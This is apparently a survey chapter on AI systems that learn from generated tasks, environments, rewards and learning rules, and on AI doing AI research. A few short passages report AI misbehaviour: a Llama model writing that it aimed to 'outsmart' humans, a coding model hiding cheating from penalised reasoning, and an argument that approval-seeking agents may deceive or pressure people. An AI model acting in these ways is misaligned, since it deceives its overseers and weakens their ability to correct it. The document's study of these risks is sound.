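- The **adversary** builds the tasks. In the main experiment these were mazes, and it placed the start, the goal and the walls.

After both agents have tried a maze several times, the estimated regret is

regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

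Training rewards the antagonist and the adversary for high regret and the protagonist for low regret. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point minus 0.01 for each step, and failing earns 0. The adversary might consider four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, 5 steps to the goal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Detour around a wall, 20 steps | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
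| Long maze, 60 steps | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protagonist finds its way around the wall once in eight tries, so its average is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. The detour has the highest regret, so the adversary gets the highest reward by building mazes like it. Once the protagonist has learned the detour, its average there rises to 0.80 and the regret falls to 0. The long maze then gives the adversary the highest reward, and the curriculum moves from easy to hard without anyone planning it.

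An adversary rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail would be equally happy with the last two mazes, and it is much easier to wall off a goal than to design a long maze. Dennis and colleagues trained such an adversary for comparison, and also tried placing everything at random. They then tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed:

| Training mazes | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
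|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built to make the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| Built for high regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did clearly better, though it still failed most of the time. The accuracy of its regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret if all three networks reach an equilibrium, but that is not guaranteed in practice. The adversary can also only rearrange parts that people have given it.

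### How much the curriculum and the number of tasks matter

AdA's curriculum estimates regret with less computation because it doesn't need a second agent. It uses the network's prediction error, which is the gap between the value it predicted and the value estimated after the next step. The tic-tac-toe program used the same kind of gap to correct its table. The curriculum keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest errors and trains AdA on those. A new task enters the archive if its error is larger than the smallest one there. Only errors on the last try count, because large errors are normal while an agent is still exploring.

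Bauer and colleagues compared the archive with a simpler filter, which rejects a task if AdA already does well in more than half of ten test runs, or if its results hardly differ from those of a player that stands still. Both methods did far better than choosing tasks at random, and the archive did best, especially when AdA had many tries. The selected tasks also became more complex as training went on, although neither method was designed to favor complexity.

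The researchers trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and on the full 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher with the larger pool, and the gain was bigger for the larger network, so even a pool of 200 million tasks limited performance. The complexity of the tasks also mattered. In another experiment, making the network larger helped less when the tasks were simple, for example when all the worlds had flat floors.

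These comparisons support broad training, although Bauer and colleagues trained each version only once. They report that results varied little between runs. Broad training also worked only with the right network. An older design without an attention mechanism for looking back at its memory failed to adapt, and the largest network did worse than a small one unless it began by imitating a small, already trained network.

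### SIMA 2 and the knowledge it started with

AdA began with no knowledge of anything outside XLand, but DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that also understands images. SIMA 2 plays commercial video games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, and it follows instructions in ordinary language. For example, it walks to the red house when asked to go to the one "colored like a ripe tomato".

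Most of SIMA 2's training data came from people playing games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. They either described their actions afterwards or followed another person's instructions as they played. SIMA 2 first imitated these recordings, then practised tasks by reinforcement learning. People had suggested most of these tasks, and a program could check the results, for instance by reading a message on the screen.

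In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%.

The more important test used two games that SIMA 2 had never played. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something next to it, but SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. On their first attempts, people new to the games completed about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample of the *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agent, because people often ran out of time while the agent tended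 to explore badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

SIMA 1 also trained on many games, so breadth alone evidently did not give it much skill in new ones. The most obvious difference is that SIMA 2 has Gemini's general knowledge, particularly of *Minecraft*, which people have written a great deal about. But SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training than SIMA 1, and the two comparisons don't separate the effects of these two differences.

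After its game training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 8% on a coding test, 15% on school contest maths and 20% on graduate-level science, all in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they would probably have been worse if the developers had not mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the recordings. By contrast, language models that played text games usually got better at exams. The difference may be that SIMA 2 mostly imitated key presses and mouse movements, which contain no written reasoning, since a text model that imitated game moves without any reasoning also got much worse.

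### Practice in generated worlds

People can't record demonstrations for every new game, so the SIMA Team also tried having the agent learn from its own attempts. One copy of Gemini looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another copy of Gemini watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to agree with human preferences. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

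In *ASKA*, SIMA 2 at first reached 50 points, the threshold for success, on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it reached the threshold on all of them and averaged a higher score than experienced human players. But Gemini provided both the rewards and these final scores, so some of the improvement could come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly. The agent's later progress in the game is better evidence of improvement. With a person giving it instructions, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

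The same loop can run in a world that no programmer has built. Genie 3, another DeepMind system, is a neural network that generates a realistic scene from a text description and updates the images as someone moves through it with a keyboard and mouse. MuZero's learned model, by contrast, did not have to produce images. After SIMA 2 practised tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, it improved on most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

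Neural networks thus supplied the world, the tasks and the reward, which people have had to design in most of the systems so far. But these were short navigation tasks. A longer task, like building a house, would need the generated world to stay consistent for much longer, and nothing in the loop checks that it does. The SIMA Team also reports that SIMA 2 has a short memory, has trouble with long tasks that take many steps of reasoning, and is still imprecise with the mouse and keyboard.

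### Small games without instructions

*ASKA* and *Minecraft* have a lot in common with SIMA 2's training games, including gathering wood, fighting and building. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tried to make games that resemble nothing a player has seen. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and has up to five action keys, an undo key and sometimes the option to click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers considered two games too similar if a program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

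A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the level scores

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

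(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

The designers say that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. Many testers failed games that count as solvable.

Models improved remarkably fast during 2026, as the results published by ARC Prize show:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
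| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Part of the rise comes from a change in the test set-up. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to every customer and were not developed for this test. Even in the standard set-up,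 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where things were and what each control did. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted.

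The cause of the early failures is less clear. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five of the games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it had scored only 0.4% on the official test. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the grid and reasoning about space. But the rewritten games were not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are about space. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives evidence against blaming perception. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy tool, although the game looked the same. The same tool made no difference on another game.

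We can't tell from the final scores whether training on a wide range of tasks produced them, because companies rarely publish a list of the environments they train on and could have practised on thousands of similar games. Preparation of this kind evidently helps. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, in which people build systems specifically for the test, scoring 72.56% with a system that can run offline. However, the private games are deliberately different from the public examples, so developers could not simply have practised on the answers.

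Skill at older ARC puzzles did not reliably carry over to ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where all the examples are visible from the start, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Discovering the rules by acting, as ARC-AGI-3 requires, seems to take more than skill at solving puzzles.

ARC Prize doesn't consider the perfect score to be proof of general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules, a definite end, and usually a chance to start again after a mistake, none of which a bicycle maker has when entering Portugal.

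### From virtual worlds to robots

The SIMA Team hopes that skills from virtual worlds will eventually transfer to robots, but it did not test SIMA 2 on one. In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy only in simulation and used it to control a real robot hand, though for one narrow task. Many recent robots have learned mainly by a method other than training in simulation.

According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google DeepMind says that Gemini Robotics 2, introduced in July 2026, can make a humanoid robot walk, crouch, reach and handle objects. Robot models like the earlier ones in this family learned from recorded demonstrations, according to the SIMA Team, not by playing games. In the usual method, described in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, someone remotely controls the robot while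 it does a job hundreds of times, and a model learns to copy the movements. Robots trained this way have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras, with no sense of touch. The method is closer to AlphaGo's study of expert games than to its self-play.

Variety still matters for these models, but in robot bodies and tasks. A single trained version of Gemini Robotics 2 controlled both a humanoid with two kinds of hand and a two-armed robot with a gripper, as humanoid.guide also reports.

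General-purpose language models can also direct robots. Unlike AdA, which learned only by acting in virtual worlds, these models draw on broad knowledge from text and images, and on any practice their developers have given them.

How much a language model can do with a robot depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, and do much better when they send commands to a pretrained controller. Engineers often train controllers for walking and balance by reinforcement learning in simulation, much as OpenAI trained its robotic hand. This game-like training helps keep the robot upright while the language model directs where it goes.

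Speed is one reason for this division of labour. *Robot-Use Agents* cites the long delays between a language model's commands, caused by slow reasoning and the internet connection. DeepMind chose the small Flash-Lite model for SIMA 2 because a larger one would have reacted too slowly, and a late reaction matters less in a video game than when a robot has started to fall.

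## AI systems that write rewards, environments and learning rules

A robot's walking controller learns from a reward that somebody had to write. When Booth and colleagues surveyed people who work on reinforcement learning, 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% thought their own rewards were suboptimal. Researchers have also used computers to do the trial and error, producing rewards, simulators, practice tasks and learning rules.

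### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe and do. The system then ran a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward programs.
2. Each program that runs without errors trains a new policy with PPO.
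3. A separate success measure, F, scores each policy. For a cup-turning task, F might be 1 if the cup ends up the right way round and 0 otherwise.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its F score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that program.

Eureka tried up to 400 reward programs per task, over five runs of five rounds each. The record in step 4 matters because F alone doesn't show which part of a reward is failing. Removing the record lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%.

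For turning an object to a target position, one of GPT-4's rewards had the form

reward = 0.5 · exp(−30d) + 0.3 · (closeness of the fingertips) − 0.2 · (speed penalty)

where d is the remaining rotation error. An earlier version had 20 in place of 30. When d is 0.05, the change lowers the first exponential from 0.37 to 0.22, while a perfect turn still gives 1, so the policy has more to gain from finishing precisely.

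The speed penalty is stranger. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)) above that. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at 1.5, so an object that spins very fast is barely penalized. GPT-4 presumably intended the opposite. Eureka evaluates a reward by the F score of the policy it produces, so it can keep a reward even if one of the reward's parts makes little sense.

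Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. However, their breakdown counts 24 tasks (83%) on which Eureka either beat the experts or did about as well. The PPO settings favoured the experts, because engineers had tuned them for the experts' rewards. But Eureka could pick the best of hundreds of rewards using F, the same measure used in the comparison, which gave it an advantage too.

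Eureka did even better when it started from a reward written by an expert. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

GPT-4 took over the reward shaping, while people still defined success through F. For tasks without a usable F, Ma and colleagues tried written comments instead. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and told GPT-4 what to change. Most of 20 volunteers preferred the resulting gait to the slightly faster one Eureka had found using F.

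People also planned the curriculum that taught Eureka's simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to spin it. Without the first stage, it never completed a single cycle.

### Code World Models: from a rulebook to a simulator

A reward also needs an environment. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator from a game's English rules and the records of five games in which the players moved at random.

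Gemini writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position, works out what each player can see and scores the result. Each move in the recorded games is used to test whether the program computes the correct next position. If a test fails, Gemini uses the error message to revise the program. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

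Card games need one more program, which guesses what the player can't see. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, a player might hold a king and see a queen on the table. The program proposes a complete history of the game, including a card for the opponent, and the simulator replays it. If the replay shows the player the same cards and bets as the real game, the guess is possible, though not necessarily likely.

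The table gives results for the five games with hidden information when the recordings showed all the cards. Lehrach and colleagues invented Quadranto and Hand of War, so Gemini can't have been trained on them.

| Game | Average calls to Gemini | New moves simulated correctly | Guesses consistent with what the player saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
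| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 500 (the limit) | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Gin rummy has a complicated scoring procedure with several stages, and Gemini never got it right.

The system also played five games without hidden information, including backgammon and an unfamiliar variant of chess. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five. It played about as well as a tree search that used the true rules. It beat or matched Gemini in every hidden-information game except Hand of War. Its success at gin rummy means little, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

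Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a correct simulator. When the recordings contained only what one player could see, the programs for Bargaining passed every test but handled only 67% of new situations correctly. Five random games may never reach the situations where a rule matters.

MuZero learned its model from a huge number of games, whereas Gemini needed only five because people had already written down the rules. Designers of such a system no longer have to program the simulator, but someone has to supply a rulebook and reliable records. In GAMESMITH, GPT-5 also invented the rules, within templates that people had written.

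Office software lies between games and the market report, because the software follows rules even though its users don't. Microsoft's *Echoverse* describes twelve generated worlds for training agents that use a computer. Ten imitate whole applications, filled with realistic data, and two give practice with a single awkward control, such as a date picker. Training on all twelve raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5% to 67.1%, within fourteen points of GPT-5.4's.

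Each world comes with tasks and a program that grades the result by inspecting the application's database. An agent can fail because of its own mistake or because of a flaw in the world, so the developers use some failures as training data and others to repair the environment, the tasks or the grader. Such checking is unnecessary in Go, where the rules can't be wrong.

### Absolute Zero: a model sets its own exercises

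Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming exercises that it made up itself. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output. Suppose the program subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, so that the input [3, 9, 4] gives 6. The model can practise in three ways:

- **Predict the output.** Given the program and [3, 9, 4], it should answer 6.
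- **Find an input.** Given the program and 6, it can answer [3, 9, 4], [0, 6] or any other list that works.
- **Write the program.** Given a description and several inputs with their outputs, it has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

Python computes the true output and checks the answers. Before accepting an exercise, the system runs it twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times. It also rejects programs that use certain risky packages.

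The same model sets the exercises and solves them. As a solver it earns a reward for correct answers. As a setter it earns

1 − (the solver's success rate)

or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. With eight attempts, one success earns the setter 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest exercise that the model ever solves. Like the regret in PAIRED, it makes trivial and impossible tasks worthless.

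The "zero" is the number of training exercises collected by people. The results below are averages over standard coding and maths tests, and the comparison models start from the same two versions of Qwen.

| Starting model | Further training | Collected examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 39.8% |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 46.3% |
| | Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.8% |
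| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 40.2% |
| | PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 41.5% |
| | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 44.3% |
| | Absolute Zero | 0 | 50.4% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the last row, which has the best score of any model they compared at this size. But on the ordinary Qwen model, a large collection of maths problems worked slightly better than self-made exercises. Both results are impressive for a system without collected exercises, but the method's advantage depends on the starting model.

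Practice on code also improved maths scores, by 10.9 points for the ordinary Qwen model and 15.2 for the coding version. This is trained-model transfer, since the training included no maths tests. But Qwen's maths scores can also rise after training with random rewards, and Absolute Zero raised a Llama model's average score by only 3.2 points, from 16.0% to 19.2%. Training the same Llama model on collected maths problems raised its average to 20.5%.

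Training the model to set better exercises made surprisingly little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary Qwen model only to solve exercises, but still had it invent them, its average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. The model's instructions had also included examples of earlier exercises to prompt it to produce something different, and removing these lowered the average to 43.8%. Variety in the exercises seems to have mattered more than training the model to set them.

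The model chose individual exercises within a setup that people designed, which consisted of three forms of exercise, the programming language, the checks and the reward for setting good exercises. Zhao and colleagues also found that such a system still needs human supervision. During training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

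### DiscoRL: learning how to learn

In all these systems, people wrote the learning rule. The tic-tac-toe program's rule moves an old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one, and someone set α to 0.1. A program could instead choose α by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the best results.

Suppose an estimate starts at 0 and the program updates it once. In one environment every game is a win, so the correct value is 1. The update moves the estimate to α, and the squared error is (1 − α)². In a second environment, a coin toss decides whether the result is +1 or −1, so the correct value is 0. The update moves the estimate to α or −α, and the squared error is α². If the environments count equally, the total error is

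(1 − α)² + α²

which is smallest when α is 0.5. If there are three coin-toss environments for every certain win, the total is (1 − α)² + 3α², and the best α is 0.25. The best learning rule therefore depends on the environments in which the program looks for it.

Rather than choosing one number, DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*) replaces the whole learning formula with a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

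The meta-network starts with random numbers, so at first its updates are useless. Hundreds of agents use it to learn, each in its own environment. The system then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and makes the changes that would have improved it. After many repetitions, the meta-network has become a learning rule that can train new agents.

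Each agent also makes some predictions that people give no set meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards or how varied the agent's later choices would be. Some of the same researchers had worked on this idea five years earlier in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which still described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value of a position.

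DeepMind produced two versions of the rule:

| Rule | Environments used to find it | Unseen environments used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with automatically generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. Crafter is a survival game, and NetHack is a dungeon game displayed in text characters.

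*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, where a human tester scores 1, and beat earlier rules designed by people. The score is the average of the middle half of the results. DeepMind developed the rule on these games, so environments not used to develop it are a better test. Oh and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several such environments, even though their inputs and actions were very different. The rule performed better when they used more varied and more complex environments to find it.

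The meta-network combines the two kinds of transfer in an unusual way. It is a trained model that works in new environments without further training, but it carries over a method, so every new agent still has to learn its game from scratch.

People no longer wrote the rule that updates the agents, but they still wrote the rule that updates the meta-network, chose the environments and designed the networks. All the environments were games or simulations with a score, so the results don't show that the learned rule would help on tasks without one.

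### How much of AI research AI does

AI systems can now carry out many steps of a research project besides choosing a reward or a learning rule. CORE-Bench gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results, which doesn't require choosing what to study. Success on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

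In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported. The estimate was for August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company arrived at it:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
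2. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, AI does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise, and at AL5 it works without people.

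Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did no category of work fully on its own. In February, it had led less than 1% of the work.

A rise that large probably reflects a real change, but the exact figure is less certain because Claude rated its own contribution, and the AI judge of freelance projects was too lenient with newer models. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of the time a project takes, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the project would be finished 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be finished ten times as fast, so the steps that people still lead can limit the speed of the whole project.

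Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such AI can be a major help without making progress faster than before if the problems are also getting harder, so his statement doesn't necessarily conflict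 with the October report. But the October report is stronger evidence about speed because it rested on measurements.

As AI does more of the work, people check a smaller share of it directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those. How well the work is checked therefore depends mostly on how well people have designed the monitors.

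### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers also have to decide which experiment is worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, from October 2026, tests this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant, so programming skill doesn't decide the outcome.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts' attempts on each task, so it needed about 43% as much computing for comparable progress. This efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

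An earlier Anthropic experiment compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Models did worse when they had to judge proposals without seeing any results. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time at its highest effort, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the answers 77% of the time.

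Agreement between the researchers was only 53% on their initial scores. It reached 68% after they had discussed the proposals and Anthropic had kept the judgements they were most confident about. A model that disagrees with them may therefore have worse judgement, or just different judgement. TasteVal avoids this problem by using experimental results, but people had already chosen its eight questions and decided what would count as progress. In TASTE, the researchers also have to judge the value of the question.

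### Whether experience is enough

David Silver worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and DiscoRL, and he has made an ambitious case for learning from reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue roughly as follows:

1. Collecting reward in a complex environment takes many abilities. A squirrel that only seeks food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and deal with winter and other squirrels.
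2. All these abilities serve the same goal, so they don't each need a goal of their own.
3. A powerful enough learner would acquire them by trial and error, because they bring more reward.
4. Such a learner could therefore become generally intelligent in a rich enough environment.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is offered as a hypothesis. The paper doesn't guarantee that the learner would need only a practical amount of experience. AlphaStar's poor results without human data suggest that the amount needed could be a serious obstacle, though AlphaGo Zero overcame it in Go.

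Silver and Sutton made a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as maths and programming, and that imitating people can't produce knowledge nobody has. They therefore propose that future agents learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years instead of in short conversations. The agents' rewards should come from effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn from experience without relying on human data.

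AlphaProof produced far more proofs through practice than people had written in Lean. But it started from human text and proofs, so it doesn't show that experience could have replaced them.

A common objection is that choosing the reward is the hard part. For the market report, a reward based on effects in the world might be the bicycle maker's profit in Portugal after two years. If the report advises against entering and the client agrees, the profit is zero, however good the advice was. Subtracting the profit the company would have made by ignoring the advice would fix this, but nobody can observe that number. A reward based on the client's satisfaction would be easy to collect but would bring back the problem of flattery.

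Silver and Sutton anticipate some of this, suggesting that a neural network could combine many measurements into a reward and adjust the combination when users are dissatisfied. A user who wants to get fitter would not need to write a formula combining heart rate, sleep and steps. This resembles the version of Eureka that learned from written comments, in which people judged the results but no longer wrote the reward.

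Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a capable agent learning to increase a signal of human approval may find that deceiving or pressuring people works better than helping them. Silver and Sutton had already suggested that people could correct a reward gradually, as they notice problems. That seems reasonable for visible, reversible mistakes, but it is much weaker against an agent that has learned to hide them, as OpenAI's coding model did when researchers penalised signs of cheating in its reasoning.

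*Reward is enough* is about what a learner could achieve with a given reward, so the objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does mean that people could still have to do the most difficult part of the design even if the hypothesis is true.

Demis Hassabis expects general AI to combine models of how the world works, search and planning like AlphaGo's, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Code World Models already combine the first two on a small scale. Gemini supplied the model of the game, tree search used it to plan, and the combination usually beat Gemini playing alone.

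Silver and Sutton, like Hassabis, expect agents to plan with models of the world, but they put more weight on what an agent can learn from its own experience, while he puts more on combining systems that already work. DiscoRL is good evidence that learning can replace at least one part that people used to design. For now, combining existing systems has produced a wider range of results, and it relies heavily on what people have already written down.
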